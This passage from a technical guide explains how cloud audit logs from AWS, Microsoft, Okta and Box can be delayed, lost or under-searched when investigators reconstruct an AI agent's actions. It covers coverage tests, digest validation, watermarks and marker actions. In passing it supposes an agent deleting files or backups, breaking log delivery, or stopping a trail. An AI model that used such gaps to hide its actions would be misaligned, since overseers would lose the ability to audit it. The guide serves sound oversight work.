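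5. Wait longer than the longest documented delay, then check again after several days.
6. Search by account and time rather than by the name of the event, which may differ from the one in the documentation. Look in the provider's own log as well as the customer's tool, since a record can also disappear on its way to the tool or be missing from an incomplete search.
7. Open each record and check that it identifies the actor, the resource and the result. A record that a file was deleted is not much use if it doesn't identify the file.
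8. Repeat the test regularly, and after any change to licences, settings or the agent's tools. Datadog found the second fault only because it tested again after the fix.

A single successful trial shows that the provider can record an action, but not that it always does. Suppose the provider misses a share p of these actions at random. The chance that all n trials leave a record is then (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still plausible after n successes is the one that makes this chance 5%:

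p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials, all recorded | Share of actions the provider could still be missing |
|---|---|
| 1 | up to 95% |
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 30 | up to 10% |
| 300 | up to 1% |

Ten trials are enough to find a type of event that the provider never records, but they could easily miss an occasional fault. The few actions that would do the most damage, such as deleting backups, deserve many more trials, ideally scripted and spread over several days. The formula assumes that failures are independent. If they cluster in time, 300 trials in one afternoon could all succeed and still be weak evidence about the following week.

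### What an absent record proves

If an agent may have deleted a file and the log has no record of a deletion, how likely is it that the agent deleted the file anyway? The answer depends on two numbers:

- a is the probability that the agent deleted the file, judged from other evidence before searching the log.
- c is the probability that the search would find a record if the agent had deleted it.

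If the log never contains records of deletions that did not happen, the probability that the agent deleted the file despite the absent record is

a(1 − c) / (1 − ac)

The table shows the result when the investigator starts with even odds, so that a is 50%.

| Chance that a deletion would leave a record the search finds (c) | Probability of a deletion when there is no record |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
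| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

In the first row, the customer never turned on data events, so finding no record doesn't change the probability. In the last row, the missing record is strong evidence, but not proof, that the action didn't happen. A customer who has run 30 successful trials can rule out a miss rate much above 10%, the rate in the third row.

Even a large deletion can leave no records, because most coverage gaps are not random. If each record had an independent 10% chance of being missing, the chance of losing all the records of 40 deletions would be negligible. But a trail that does not log data events misses all 40. An investigator who finds no records should therefore check the settings that applied during the session, which may have changed since, before drawing any conclusion about the agent.

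When an action has no record, other evidence can often show whether it happened. The simplest evidence is the resource itself. If the file is still there with its original contents, the agent probably did not delete it. This check cannot detect reads, which leave the file unchanged. Related records can also help. For the period when the Copilot Studio events were missing, Datadog suggested searching for sign-ins to Copilot Studio and for its more general API records. These show who was using the tool at the time, but not which settings they changed.

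An investigator's report should state what the log was able to record. "We found no record of a deletion, and the trail was logging deletions in this bucket throughout the session" is easier to defend than "The agent deleted nothing", which is a much stronger claim. The first wording also shows the reader which settings to check.

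## How do recorded events go missing before an investigator sees them?

Even when a provider has recorded an action, the record may not reach the investigator. In September 2024, a fault at Microsoft destroyed some records, including sign-ins, before they reached any log that customers could read. In other cases the record still exists, but a search stops early, a download expires or one product never receives its copy. Investigators can often recover these records, though usually only for a limited time.

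### Microsoft's lost logs of September 2024

Microsoft runs programs called monitoring agents on its servers to collect log data and upload it to a central platform. Each agent also saves the data in a cache on its own server.

In 2024 Microsoft changed these programs to deal with a limit in its logging service, and the change introduced a bug. Microsoft's review of the incident, quoted in Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer's security logs for a month*, explains how the bug led to the loss:

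1. A collection program received instructions to change its upload address several times in quick succession, while an upload to the first address was still running.
2. The threads that handled uploads began to block each other, a condition known as deadlock. More and more threads stopped until the program could upload nothing.
3. The program kept collecting records and saving them in its cache.
4. If the program or its server restarted in time, it uploaded everything in the cache, and the records were only late.
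5. If the cache filled up first, the program overwrote the oldest records with new ones. Nobody can recover the overwritten records.

Each server therefore lost records if its cache filled before the program restarted. The number of hours lost was the time from when uploading stopped to the restart, minus the time the cache took to fill. In a hypothetical case where the cache fills in 6 hours and the program restarts after 20, the first 14 hours of records are lost and the last 6 hours arrive together. If cache sizes were similar, busy servers lost more because their caches filled sooner.

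The fault began at about 23:00 UTC on 2 September, according to Mitiga's *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security* (2024). Microsoft detected it on 5 September and by 19 September was restarting the programs or servers as a temporary remedy. The customer notification quoted by Business Insider gives 2 to 19 September as the period of the fault, but several services had incomplete logs for longer. Mitiga, a security company, lists these dates:

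| Service | Incomplete data | Dates in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Entra | Sign-in and activity logs | 5 September to 3 October |
| Sentinel | Security alerts | 5 September to 3 October |
| Azure Monitor | Diagnostic logs | 5 September to 3 October |
| Azure Healthcare APIs | Diagnostic logs | 7 to 20 September |
| Azure Logic Apps (automated workflows) | Platform logs | 8 to 20 September |
| Azure Trusted Signing (digital signatures for software) | Signing logs | 8 to 27 September |
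| Power Platform | Minor discrepancies in reports | 9 to 19 September |
| Azure Virtual Desktop | Application Insights logs | 14 to 29 September |

The Entra losses probably matter most to investigators. Entra's records pass through Azure Monitor to Sentinel, Purview and Defender for Cloud, so those products had gaps too. Exchange and SharePoint are not listed as affected. An investigator looking at an agent session from that month might therefore find records of the files the agent read but no record of the sign-in that came first.

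It is unclear how many records Microsoft lost, since it described the logs only as "partially incomplete". Bills don't help in estimating the number, because Microsoft based Trusted Signing charges on the incomplete signing logs and so undercharged customers.

Many people who needed to know about the loss may not have heard about it from Microsoft. Its Message Center notice to administrators, *Multiple Services* (2024), is dated 3 October, a month after the fault began. The notice was a data privacy message, which only global administrators and designated privacy readers can open, so a security analyst without either role could not have read it.

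John Sheehan, a Microsoft vice president, said that the company had rolled back the change and told all affected customers. But the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two customers who had lost data and received no notification, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Mitiga advises customers to check their own tools for a drop in the number of records, even if Microsoft has not contacted them. This check should reveal a large loss, but a loss of a few per cent could easily be smaller than normal daily variation.

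### Sign-ins missing from one product for nine months

The next major fault lasted much longer but did less permanent damage. In March 2026, Microsoft disclosed that some Entra sign-ins between 17 February and 17 November 2025 had not reached Defender for Cloud Apps, its security product for monitoring activity in cloud applications, as described in Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions*. A code change had broken the connection between Entra and Defender for Cloud Apps, but Entra's own log still had the records.

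Microsoft deployed the fix on 30 November, 13 days after the end of the period it gave. It is not clear what happened in those 13 days, so investigators would do well to treat them as doubtful too. Microsoft told customers three and a half months after the fix, and again restricted the notice to global administrators and privacy readers.

During those nine months, Defender for Cloud Apps could not raise alerts about sign-ins it had not received. Its anomaly detection, which builds a baseline of normal activity, also worked from incomplete data. Sentinel had the same gap if it received sign-ins through Defender for Cloud Apps, but not if it collected them directly from Entra.

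In 2024 Microsoft lost records at the source, so every downstream product had the same gap. Comparing Sentinel with Entra would not have revealed the overwritten records, because neither had them. In 2025 the records were missing only from Defender for Cloud Apps. A customer who counted one account's sign-ins there and in Entra could have found the fault within days and filled the gap from Entra. Without such a comparison the fault was easy to miss, because Defender for Cloud Apps still showed other sign-ins.

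The late disclosure made recovery harder. Microsoft's unified audit log keeps copies of Entra's records for 180 days with a standard licence and 365 days with a premium one. On 16 March 2026, the day of the notice, the standard licence's records went back only to 17 September 2025. Standard customers who relied on that log could recover the last two months of missing sign-ins but not the first seven, while premium customers had lost only about the first month. Customers who had archived Entra's log themselves could recover everything.

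A company that monitors logs for its customers can have a similar fault. WatchGuard's *Managed Services Update on M365 Monitoring Interruption* (2026) describes a background task that stopped delivering some Microsoft 365 data to its monitoring service on 24 January and was fixed about 56 hours later. Microsoft's built-in alerts kept working, which is a good reason to keep them on after buying another monitoring service.

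### Searches that stop early

A search can also miss records that are in the log. Many administrators search Microsoft's unified audit log with the PowerShell command `Search-UnifiedAuditLog`. In 2023, the command began to return far fewer records than before, without any warning.

Tony Redmond had used the audit search command since 2015 and regularly searched for a whole day's records. In August 2023, the search returned exactly 120 records each time, although Redmond had asked for up to 5,000. In the example in Practical 365's *Returning Limited Search Results Might Catch You Out*, those records covered only about the last three hours of the day. An investigator using this search to check on an agent's activity that morning would have missed that activity.

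Redmond then ran the search again with the `ReturnLargeSet` option, and it returned 1,526 records covering almost the whole day. The first search had apparently missed 92% of them, though the true share may be lower because `ReturnLargeSet` also returns many duplicates.

Microsoft did not publish a notice about the problem until 29 November. By then, many customers may have been copying incomplete results into their own archives for months. One reader who tracked the use of Power BI, Microsoft's reporting tool, had been worried by an apparent drop in usage, which appeared because searches were returning fewer records. The reader thought the drop had begun in mid-May but could not recover the older missing records, because the organisation's log went back only 90 days.

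Redmond also found that Microsoft had renamed the event for deleting a SharePoint or OneDrive file from `FileDeleted` to `FileRecycled` without telling customers. Scripts that searched for the old name then found no deletions. A customer using such a script to check whether an agent had deleted anything would have been falsely reassured.

### The switch for complete results

In March 2024, Microsoft (2024) announced a new option, `HighCompleteness`, that makes the command's searches slower but more thorough. It acknowledged that very large searches can time out and "may miss some results". When it announced the general release, Microsoft (2024) warned more broadly that a search with the option off "may have missing search results".

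A fast search can still return every record. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Search-UnifiedAuditLog Gets High Completeness Capability* (2024) compared normal and high-completeness searches on 180 days of one user's records. The normal search took 11.5 seconds and returned 950 records, of which 704 were unique. The high-completeness search took 4 minutes 22 seconds and returned 704. The normal search probably missed nothing, but this was a small search, and Microsoft's original warning was about very large ones.

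In another test, the thorough search returned 119,507 records in just under 17 minutes, while a normal search stops at 50,000. But it was unreliable. Microsoft refused further searches after five in about 20 minutes, and some attempts timed out or ended in server errors.

In December 2024 Microsoft announced that from late January 2025 it would apply high completeness to every search made with the Search-UnifiedAuditLog command. Microsoft's original notice, *Change in behavior of the HighCompleteness parameter in the Search-UnifiedAuditLog cmdlet* (2024), stated that a search without it "only returns a subset of results".

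Redmond objected that the high-completeness search was too slow and often failed. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Proposes a Horrible Change for the Search-UnifiedAuditLog Cmdlet* (2024) describes a normal search that found 3,879 records of file activity in 31 seconds. The same search with high completeness never finished in many attempts over several days.

On 27 January 2025, Microsoft postponed the change to an unspecified date because customers were concerned about performance. In March 2025 its documentation still described the option as opt-in. Copies of the December notice are still online, so an administrator could easily believe that every search is now complete. It is safer to turn the option on in each search that needs complete results. If the search fails, dividing it into shorter periods may help, because the largest searches are the most likely to time out.

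Even a search that works correctly limits how many records it returns. According to Microsoft's *Search-UnifiedAuditLog*, the limit is 100 records by default, 50,000 with `ReturnLargeSet`, and 5,000 if the customer asks for results sorted by date instead. If the customer switches between the last two modes within one search, the limit is 10,000.

A search can also miss events because of how the command interprets dates and times. If the user gives a date without a time, the command uses midnight at the start of that day, so a search from 1 May to 2 May leaves out all of 2 May. It also treats times as UTC unless the user specifies a time zone. In May, an investigator in New York who enters 9:00 to 17:00, meaning local time, would instead search from 5:00 to 13:00 local time and miss the last four hours.

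### A running total that can end a search too soon

In May 2026 Microsoft changed another part of the command's output. The `ResultCount` included with each set of results used to be the total that the search expected to find, but is now the number found so far. A new value, `moreRecordsAvailable`, is true while the search is still retrieving records and false when it has finished. Microsoft warned that existing scripts might need updating.

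The following simplified script would have worked before the change. It requests up to 5,000 records at a time and stops when it has as many as `ResultCount`:

```
$records = @()
do {
  $page = Search-UnifiedAuditLog -StartDate $start -EndDate $end `
          -SessionId "run-42" -SessionCommand ReturnLargeSet -ResultSize 5000
  $records += $page
} while ($records.Count -lt $page[0].ResultCount)
```

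Suppose there are 12,000 matching records, and the new running total equals the number of records returned so far:

| Request | Records received so far | Old `ResultCount` | New `ResultCount` | `moreRecordsAvailable` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5,000 | 12,000 | 5,000 | True |
| 2nd | 10,000 | 12,000 | 10,000 | True |
| 3rd | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 | False |

Before the change, the script made all three requests. Now it stops after the first, because it has retrieved 5,000 records and `ResultCount` is also 5,000. It misses the other 7,000 records without reporting an error. `ReturnLargeSet` returns records unsorted, so the missing ones may be spread across the whole period, and a chart of activity over time might show no obvious gap.

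The script should instead continue until `moreRecordsAvailable` is false. Scripts that ignore the count and repeat the request until they get an empty page should be less affected. One of Redmond's readers, Nuno Mota, did this separately for every hour of the day, with a new session ID each time, and still wasn't certain of having every record.

### Downloads that leave holes

Customers who need a continuous copy of the log usually download content blobs through the Management Activity API. Microsoft sets several limits on these downloads that can leave holes in the copy:

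- **Long periods:** one request should cover no more than 24 hours. A longer request may produce an error, which is easy to notice, or partial results, which are not. Microsoft tells customers to disregard any results from such a request.
- **Several pages:** if the list of blobs is too long for one response, Microsoft cuts it short and includes the address of the next page. A program that ignores this address gets only the first part of the list.
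- **Default times:** if a request gives no start or end time, Microsoft uses the previous 24 hours. A program that runs once a day but starts ten minutes late would miss ten minutes of blobs.
- **Expiry:** a blob is available for seven days. If a collector breaks down and nobody repairs it for nine days, the first two days of blobs have expired.
- **Too many requests:** each organisation can initially make about 2,000 requests a minute, and more with an E5 licence. Above its limit, Microsoft refuses requests, and the program has to try them again later.

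Stopping a subscription leaves a permanent gap in the download, even if the customer restarts it an hour later. A collector that stops its subscription during maintenance therefore loses access to blobs it could have downloaded if it had only paused downloading. Records missing because of a stopped subscription or expired blobs can still be retrieved from the unified audit log until their retention period ends.

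A search of Entra's sign-in or audit log may show no results because Microsoft has refused the request, according to a warning Microsoft added to its documentation in June 2026. The administrator sees an empty page, and the error (code 429, "Too Many Requests") appears only in a trace of the network traffic. Refusals depend on how busy the system is, so a search that worked earlier in the day can later show no results.

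An investigator looking for an agent's sign-ins could easily mistake an empty search result for evidence that it never signed in. Microsoft recommends searching shorter periods until results appear, or sending the logs to Log Analytics, where searches avoid this limit. The investigator can also search the same period for an account that certainly signed in. If that search is empty too, the search itself is probably failing.

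### When CloudTrail cannot deliver to its bucket

CloudTrail can write to a storage bucket only if the bucket's access policy allows it. An administrator or agent who tightens that policy to make the bucket more secure can block CloudTrail by accident. CloudTrail then retries delivery for 30 days, during which AWS charges for the events as usual, so a normal bill is not evidence that the records arrived.

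If CloudTrail stops trying to deliver each log file after 30 days, and nobody notices the delivery failure for 40 days, the log files from the first 10 days will never arrive. AWS should still have the management events from those days in Event history, but any evidence that an agent read or deleted stored files during that time is probably gone unless another trail also recorded it.

The policy change is a management event, so Event history should show who made it. An alert that goes off when no new log file has arrived for a few hours would detect the problem on the first day in any account that is always active. It would produce false alarms in a quiet account, where hours can pass without any calls. The digest files described next can help in quiet accounts.

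### What CloudTrail's digest files prove

Someone with access to the bucket could delete a log file or remove a record from it. To make this detectable, CloudTrail can produce digest files, which list the log files it has delivered. The customer has to turn this feature on. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* and AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* describe how it works:

1. CloudTrail calculates a hash of each log file, a short value that works like a fingerprint. Changing even one character of the file gives a different hash.
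2. Every hour, CloudTrail writes a digest file with the names and hashes of the log files it delivered in that hour.
3. It adds the name, hash and signature of the previous digest, which links the digests in a chain.
4. It signs the new digest with a private key that the customer does not have. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge a new one.
5. It delivers the digest to the same bucket as the log files, in a separate folder.

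If an intruder removes a record from a log file, the file's hash no longer matches the one in the digest. If the intruder edits the digest to match, the digest's signature is no longer valid. If the intruder deletes the digest, the next digest still contains the deleted one's name and hash, so a check will find it missing.

Turning on the feature creates the digests but does not check them. To check them, the customer runs `validate-logs` separately for each Region. As AWS explains, the command starts with the most recent digest in the chosen period. It checks that the digest is in its original location and has a valid signature, then checks the hash of every log file the digest lists. It repeats this for each earlier digest until it reaches the start of the period or the chain ends.

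No later digest points to the newest one, so checking the chain cannot reveal that the newest digest was deleted. The command's output shows the period the customer requested and the period for which it found results. If the second period ends too early, the latest digests may be missing.

The summary at the end of the output can also mislead a hurried reader into thinking that every log file is intact. In one of AWS's samples, 22 of 23 digests are valid, and the last line reads "63/63 log files valid". The 63 exclude the files listed in the invalid digest, which the command can't check, so an hour of activity remains unverified.

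The command also ignores any file that no digest lists, so it will not report a forged log file added to the bucket as invalid. To check whether a file came from CloudTrail, the investigator has to run the command in its detailed mode and see whether the file appears in the output. The command works only on files in their original location, so customers should validate them before moving them.

CloudTrail delivers a digest even for an hour without any activity. A digest that lists no log files proves that CloudTrail delivered none in that hour. If the digest is missing, either something is wrong with delivery or someone has deleted it. The command `get-trail-status` shows the latest error in delivering digests.

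Each CloudTrail digest covers log files by when they arrived, not by when the actions in them took place. If an agent deletes a server at 14:58 and the record arrives at 15:03, the digest for 14:00 to 15:00 will not cover it. An empty digest for the hour of an agent session therefore does not show that the agent did nothing. When processing delays keep a log file out of its original digest, CloudTrail can list it in a backfill digest. Backfill digests have their own chain, which `validate-logs` checks after the main one.

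The digest chain can appear broken even when nobody has tampered with the logs. After a delivery fault, CloudTrail may deliver the missing digests out of order, and the chain can look broken until they have all arrived. Turning off digest delivery also breaks the chain. If a customer turns it off on 2 January and on again on 10 January, no digest will cover the log files delivered in between, so the customer can't use digests to prove that those files are genuine, even if they are.

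If an agent stops the trail, CloudTrail delivers a final digest. This digest can cover the remaining log files up to and including the record of the `StopLogging` call, so the customer may be able to prove when logging stopped and who stopped it.

A valid chain proves only that nobody has altered or removed the listed files since CloudTrail delivered them, not that every action produced a record or that every record reached a file. If a fault like Microsoft's in 2024 destroyed CloudTrail records before delivery, CloudTrail would still hash the incomplete files and sign the digests, and `validate-logs` would report the files and digests as valid.

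## When can a stretch of the log be treated as complete?

Until a late record arrives, the action it describes appears not to have happened. None of the logs described so far has a marker showing that all records from before, say, 15:00 have arrived. CloudTrail's hourly digest comes closest, but it covers the records delivered in an hour rather than the actions taken in that hour.

Even when a log is divided into hours, events can be added to an hour later. Salesforce produces an event log file for each hour. Its *Query or View Hourly Event Log Files* explains that if events arrive late, Salesforce creates another file for the same hour with a new sequence number. A customer who treated the hour as complete after downloading the first file would miss those events. It is safer to look for files created since the last download, whatever hour they cover.

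The customer therefore has to estimate how far the log is complete, and how likely the estimate is to be wrong.

### Watermarks

Engineers who process continuous streams of data have the same problem. Suppose a video service bills advertisers for each day's viewing, but some people watch offline and their phones report it days later. The service must decide how long to wait before sending the bill. *The Dataflow Model* (Akidau, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2015) describes an approach developed at Google. It distinguishes event time, when the event happened, from processing time, when the system observes it. For audit records, processing time is roughly the arrival time.

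A watermark connects the two. If the watermark at 15:20 is 15:10, all records with event times up to 15:10 should have arrived. Akidau, Begoli and colleagues (2021), in *Watermarks in Stream Processing Systems*, define it by three conditions:

1. The watermark never moves backwards.
2. Every record that arrives has an event time later than the watermark at that moment.
3. The watermark keeps advancing and eventually passes any given time.

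An estimated watermark sometimes fails the second condition, which a perfect watermark always meets. A record that arrives behind the watermark is called late data.

A perfect watermark is possible if a fixed set of servers each sends its records in order. The customer notes the latest event time received from each server and uses the earliest of these, minus a small margin for ties, as the watermark. Cloud audit logs do not arrive in order, so a record from 15:10 does not prove that everything from 15:09 has arrived. A perfect watermark is also possible if there is a maximum delay, because the customer can wait that long, but AWS, Microsoft and Google do not guarantee a maximum delay.

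A collector can easily get a perfect watermark by labelling each record with its arrival time and ignoring the event time. At 15:00, it then has every record that arrived before 15:00. This is a good way to make sure that the collector skips nothing, but it does not show whether the log contains everything the agent did before 15:00.

Estimated watermarks can be too fast, so some data arrives behind them, or too slow, so one late record delays the whole analysis. A common method is to keep the watermark a fixed time behind the newest record. Akidau and colleagues found that, in practice, this waits too long when the system is healthy and not long enough when it is having problems. They got better results by keeping a running histogram of delays, fitting a statistical curve to it and waiting long enough to cover a chosen share of records, such as 99.9%.

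A wait that covers 99.9% of audit records leaves an average of three missing from a session of 3,000. The histogram contains only records that have arrived, so it still looks normal when an outage begins and records stop coming. A watermark based on it alone would then advance too fast.

When data arrives late, someone has to decide what to do about results already reported. In one example from Akidau and colleagues, a program adds up the values in a two-minute period and reports 5. A late value of 9 then arrives, so the program reports 14. If other calculations have used the 5, the program may also have to retract it. Similarly, if a manager restarted an agent because a report at 15:40 showed no deletions, and a deletion record arrives at 17:00, the investigator has to add the record to the file, withdraw the earlier finding and tell the manager.

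### How long to wait

The chance that a session's records are complete depends on how many there are. Some notation:

- w is the time the investigator waits after the session ends.
- p is the share of events that take longer than w to arrive.
- n is the number of events in the session.

If a stretch of the log should contain n records, and each has probability p of arriving after the wait ends, then np records are missing on average at that point. If the delays are also independent, the chance that none is missing is (1 − p)^n, as in the earlier example of 100 sign-ins.

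Cox found that fewer than 1 in 3,000 CloudTrail events took more than ten minutes to arrive. Taking w as ten minutes and p as 1/3,000 gives:

| Events in the session (n) | Average number missing (np) | Chance that none is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 300 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 3.3 | 4% |

Ten minutes is therefore a reasonable wait for a short session but a poor one for a long session, even though the log delivers events equally fast in both cases. To have a chance c that nothing is missing, the investigator needs to wait until p is no more than 1 − c^(1/n). With 3,000 events and a chance of 99%, p can be at most about 1 in 300,000. Cox did not publish the delay that only 1 event in 300,000 exceeds, and a customer would need millions of past events to measure it well.

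The formula is slightly too pessimistic for sessions that last hours, because the early events have had much longer than w to arrive. It is also wrong about independence, and this matters more. CloudTrail delivers events in files, so if a file is late, every event in it is late. Suppose the 3,000 events travel in ten files of 300, and each file has a 1 in 3,000 chance of taking more than ten minutes. The chance that all ten have arrived is (1 − 1/3,000)^10, or 99.7%. The average number of missing records is the same as before, but they are distributed very differently:

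| How 3,000 records travel | Average number missing | Chance that none is missing | Number missing if any are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 | 37% | Usually 1 to 3 |
| In ten files of 300 | 1 | 99.7% | Nearly always 300 |
| In one file | 1 | 99.97% | All 3,000 |

When records are delivered in batches, a log is more likely to be complete, but an incomplete log tends to be missing more records. Cox did not report how many files the late events came from, so the exact figure for CloudTrail is unknown, though it probably lies between the extremes. A missing file of 300 records is easier to notice than one missing record because it usually leaves a gap of several minutes in a busy session.

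An outage makes delays even more dependent, because it can hold up every file for hours. During an outage, p for a ten-minute wait could be close to 1. The table applies only to ordinary days, so before using it the investigator should check the provider's status notices and the delays of the most recent records.

An agent that uses several services leaves records in several logs, and a combined timeline can be treated as complete only up to the earliest watermark among them. Stream processing systems apply the same rule to their inputs. If, at 17:00, an investigator allows 10 minutes for CloudTrail, 20 for Azure's activity log and 90 for Microsoft 365's unified audit log, the watermarks are 16:50, 16:40 and 15:30, so the combined timeline is treated as complete only up to 15:30. If the logs are independent, their chances of being complete also multiply, so three logs that are each 90% likely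 to be complete have only a 73% chance of all being complete.

The investigator only needs to wait for the logs relevant to each question. For example, CloudTrail is enough to determine whether the agent deleted a server on AWS, but determining whether it copied data from AWS and then emailed it to someone also requires Microsoft's log.

### How a collector drops late records

A long wait does not help if the customer's own software skips late records. Microsoft's *Handle ingestion delay in scheduled analytics rules* describes how this happens in Sentinel. A detection rule runs every five minutes and examines events from the last five minutes. One event arrives two minutes late. With invented clock times, for an event at 10:04 that arrives at 10:06:

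| Rule runs at | Event times it examines | Result for the 10:04 event |
|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | 10:00 to 10:05 | Not there yet |
| 10:10 | 10:05 to 10:10 | There, but too old |
| 10:15 | 10:10 to 10:15 | There, but too old |

The rule never checks the event, although a person searching the log at 10:07 would find it. A collector that copies records in the same way would also miss it, leaving a permanent gap in the customer's archive.

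Looking back seven minutes instead of five would catch the event, but it would also process some other events twice. Microsoft therefore combines the longer period with a condition that the record arrived in the last five minutes. This still fails for some records that are more than two minutes late, because they can fall outside the seven minutes by the time the rule runs. A much longer limit on event time costs little in a small log:

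```
AzureActivity
| where ingestion_time() > ago(5m)
| where TimeGenerated > ago(7d)
```

This query selects records by arrival time and uses event time only to exclude very old ones. It has to run every five minutes without fail. A more robust program would save the last arrival time it had covered and continue from there. Sentinel's near-real-time rules also select by arrival time, and they run every minute with a two-minute delay.

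The interface of Box, a file storage service, has the same weakness. In *Box Enterprise Events API missing events*, a customer described one program that regularly requested the last ten minutes of events and another that requested the same periods a day later and found more events. The customer had expected Box's `stream_position`, a bookmark that marks how far a program has read, to prevent this. Box replied that the bookmark follows event time for this type of log, so a program that has moved past 10:04 will not receive a 10:04 event that arrives afterwards. The missing events were still in Box's log, so this was a retrieval gap that the customer could repair.

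Okta, which manages sign-ins for other services, offers both kinds of request. According to a reply in *System Log API*, a thread on its developer forum, a request without an end time selects and sorts records by when Okta inserted them into the log, while a request with an end time uses event time. Adding an end time therefore removes the protection against late records.

One Okta customer may have made this mistake. In *'Delayed' events from 'System Log' API*, the customer complained that 2 to 3% of events were delayed, although Okta's documentation calls delays rare. The posted request runs from the event time of the newest record already collected to the present, so it selects by event time and misses records that arrive late. Leaving out the end time should recover most of these records, but they would still arrive late.

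A collector can also discard late records after receiving them. *MAX delay of events for system logs polling* describes a program that ignored events more than 24 hours old. Its developer later found that some events from Okta's preview environment were older than that when they arrived. Saving such records and marking them as late is better than dropping them.

Microsoft's Management Activity API selects content blobs by when they became available, so a collector that polls successive time windows doesn't miss events that arrive late. But a customer cannot query it for all the events that happened between 14:00 and 15:00. To get them, the collector has to download the blobs that became available from 14:00 until well after 15:00, then filter the records by event time.

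### Overlapping requests

Some interfaces select only by event time, so the collector has to request the same period more than once. Secureworks does this with parallel streams. For Entra sign-ins and account changes, its newer collectors run several streams every minute, lagging the present by about 1, 10, 20 and so on up to 50 minutes, and slower streams every ten minutes. For Azure's activity log, Secureworks runs ten streams every five minutes.

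Suppose a user signs in at 11:09 and the record arrives at 11:40. The six faster streams request records for that minute at roughly 11:10, 11:19, 11:29, 11:39, 11:49 and 11:59. The first four requests find nothing, and the 11:49 request finds the record. A single stream with a one-minute lag would have missed it. A 50-minute lag would have caught it, but the customer would have had to wait about 50 minutes for every sign-in, even when the record arrived immediately.

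The customer can also use overlapping requests to measure the delay by noting which stream first returned each record. For each lag, the share of records returned only by slower streams gives p. If the slowest stream still regularly returns new records, the look-back is too short. This method cannot detect records that arrive after the longest lag, so it cannot show that nothing is missing.

A collector that uses a lag without overlapping its requests checks each period only once. *Office 365 Activity Source Ingestion Lag Setting Confusion With Event Timestamp Filtering* (2026), a discussion among users of the data collection company Cribl, concerns a setting that shifts the requested period into the past. With a lag of 20 minutes, the collector requests the period from 25 to 20 minutes ago and does not request it again. One user warned that anything delayed by more than the lag would be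 lost.

Another user objected that no lag should be necessary, because the collector selects blobs by when they became available. This seems right if Microsoft always lists a blob at its stated availability time, but nobody in the discussion could confirm that it does. Secureworks also requests earlier periods again, in case Microsoft publishes some of these blobs late. This adds little work, because a collector can skip the blobs it already has.

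### Marker actions

A customer can test the log directly by performing a harmless action at a known time and waiting for its record. On AWS, the action could be `GetCallerIdentity`, which only returns the caller's identity. The regular calls that Cox suggested for quiet Regions could also work. In SharePoint or Google Drive, the customer could create a small file with a unique name.

A marker gives useful information before its record arrives, unlike a histogram of past delays. If the customer made a marker call at 15:00 and its record is still missing at 15:30, the log is at least 30 minutes behind.

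Loki Canary, a program for testing the log storage system Loki, applies this idea to a customer's own logs. As Grafana's *Audit data propagation latency and correctness using Loki Canary* explains, the program does the following by default:

1. It writes a line containing the current time every second and keeps a list of the lines it has written.
2. It watches for the lines in Loki, measures each delay, and counts any that arrive twice or out of order.
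3. If a line has not arrived after 60 seconds, it searches Loki directly, to find out whether the line is lost or only missing from the live feed.
4. It also compares the number of lines stored over the last 24 hours with the number it expected. A difference of more than three or four suggests a fault.

Loki Canary keeps a list of some older log lines and searches for them again for up to four hours, which can reveal records that arrived and later disappeared. But it writes these lines itself, so it tests only the customer's part of the route. A marker for a cloud audit log has to be a real request to the provider.

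Markers should come from the same account, Region and service as the agent's actions, and be the same kind of event. A management event marker may arrive on time even when data events are delayed. Using a separate role to generate the markers makes them easy to distinguish from the agent's own calls.

In Cox's buffer model, a marker made just after the session ends goes into either the buffer that holds the agent's last calls or a later one, so its arrival suggests that the earlier buffers have been delivered too. This inference can be badly wrong after an outage, when new events may arrive before the backlog, as they did in August 2022. Markers made throughout the session avoid this error because they would be in the backlog with the agent's records.

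Markers are much better at revealing general delays than isolated delays. If 30 markers spread over a session have all arrived, up to 10% of the other records could still plausibly be missing, by the same calculation used for 30 successful coverage tests. The markers would almost certainly not reveal a single late record among 3,000.

### Comparing channels

If a customer receives the same events through two channels, a record present in only one shows that the other is incomplete. Comparing event IDs is better than comparing totals, because a duplicate in one channel can hide a missing record.

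The comparison can also give a rough estimate of how many records are missing from both. Suppose CloudTrail sends a session's events to a storage bucket and to CloudWatch Logs. The bucket has 980 of them and CloudWatch Logs has 970, with 960 in both. Then 20 are only in the bucket and 10 are only in CloudWatch Logs. If the two channels miss records independently, the estimated number missing from both is

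20 × 10 / 960 ≈ 0.2

so the combined list of 990 is probably complete. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

The estimate's weak point is its assumption that the two channels are independent. Both depend on CloudTrail, so an event that has not reached CloudTrail is missing from both, and the estimate is too low however closely the channels agree. Comparing the channels is a good test of delivery after their routes separate, but not of the steps before that. The session transcript is more useful for checking those earlier steps because it does not come from the provider.

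A difference between channels can also be permanent. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Handling the Too Many Retries Error* (August 2024) found that Microsoft's AuditLog Query API, then a test version, returned less complete audit records than the `Search-UnifiedAuditLog` command. An investigator might wait for records that would never appear in the less complete channel. A difference that stays the same for a day is unlikely to be caused by delay.

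### Searching again later

The simplest check is to repeat the search. If a search an hour after the session finds 2,940 records and the same search a day later finds 3,000, 2% of the records found so far were late. If the second search finds nothing new, the log is probably complete, apart from records that were lost or never produced. Both searches have to use the same settings and start and end times, or the difference may come from the search itself.

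Google Security Operations, Google's product for analysing security logs, automatically reruns rules that look for a combination of events. According to Google Cloud's *Understand rule detection delays*, these rules run again about four hours later, and optionally after about 30 hours. In Google's example, a rule looks for two events that occurred at 9:03 and 9:05, but the record of the 9:03 event arrives at 10:05. The rule misses the combination at first and finds it at about 14:00.

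Google also waits at least an hour before it runs a rule that looks for the absence of an event. Treating these rules differently is sensible because late data can disprove a finding of absence, whereas a record that has arrived remains evidence of the action. But an hour is too short for some logs, including Google's own OAuth records.

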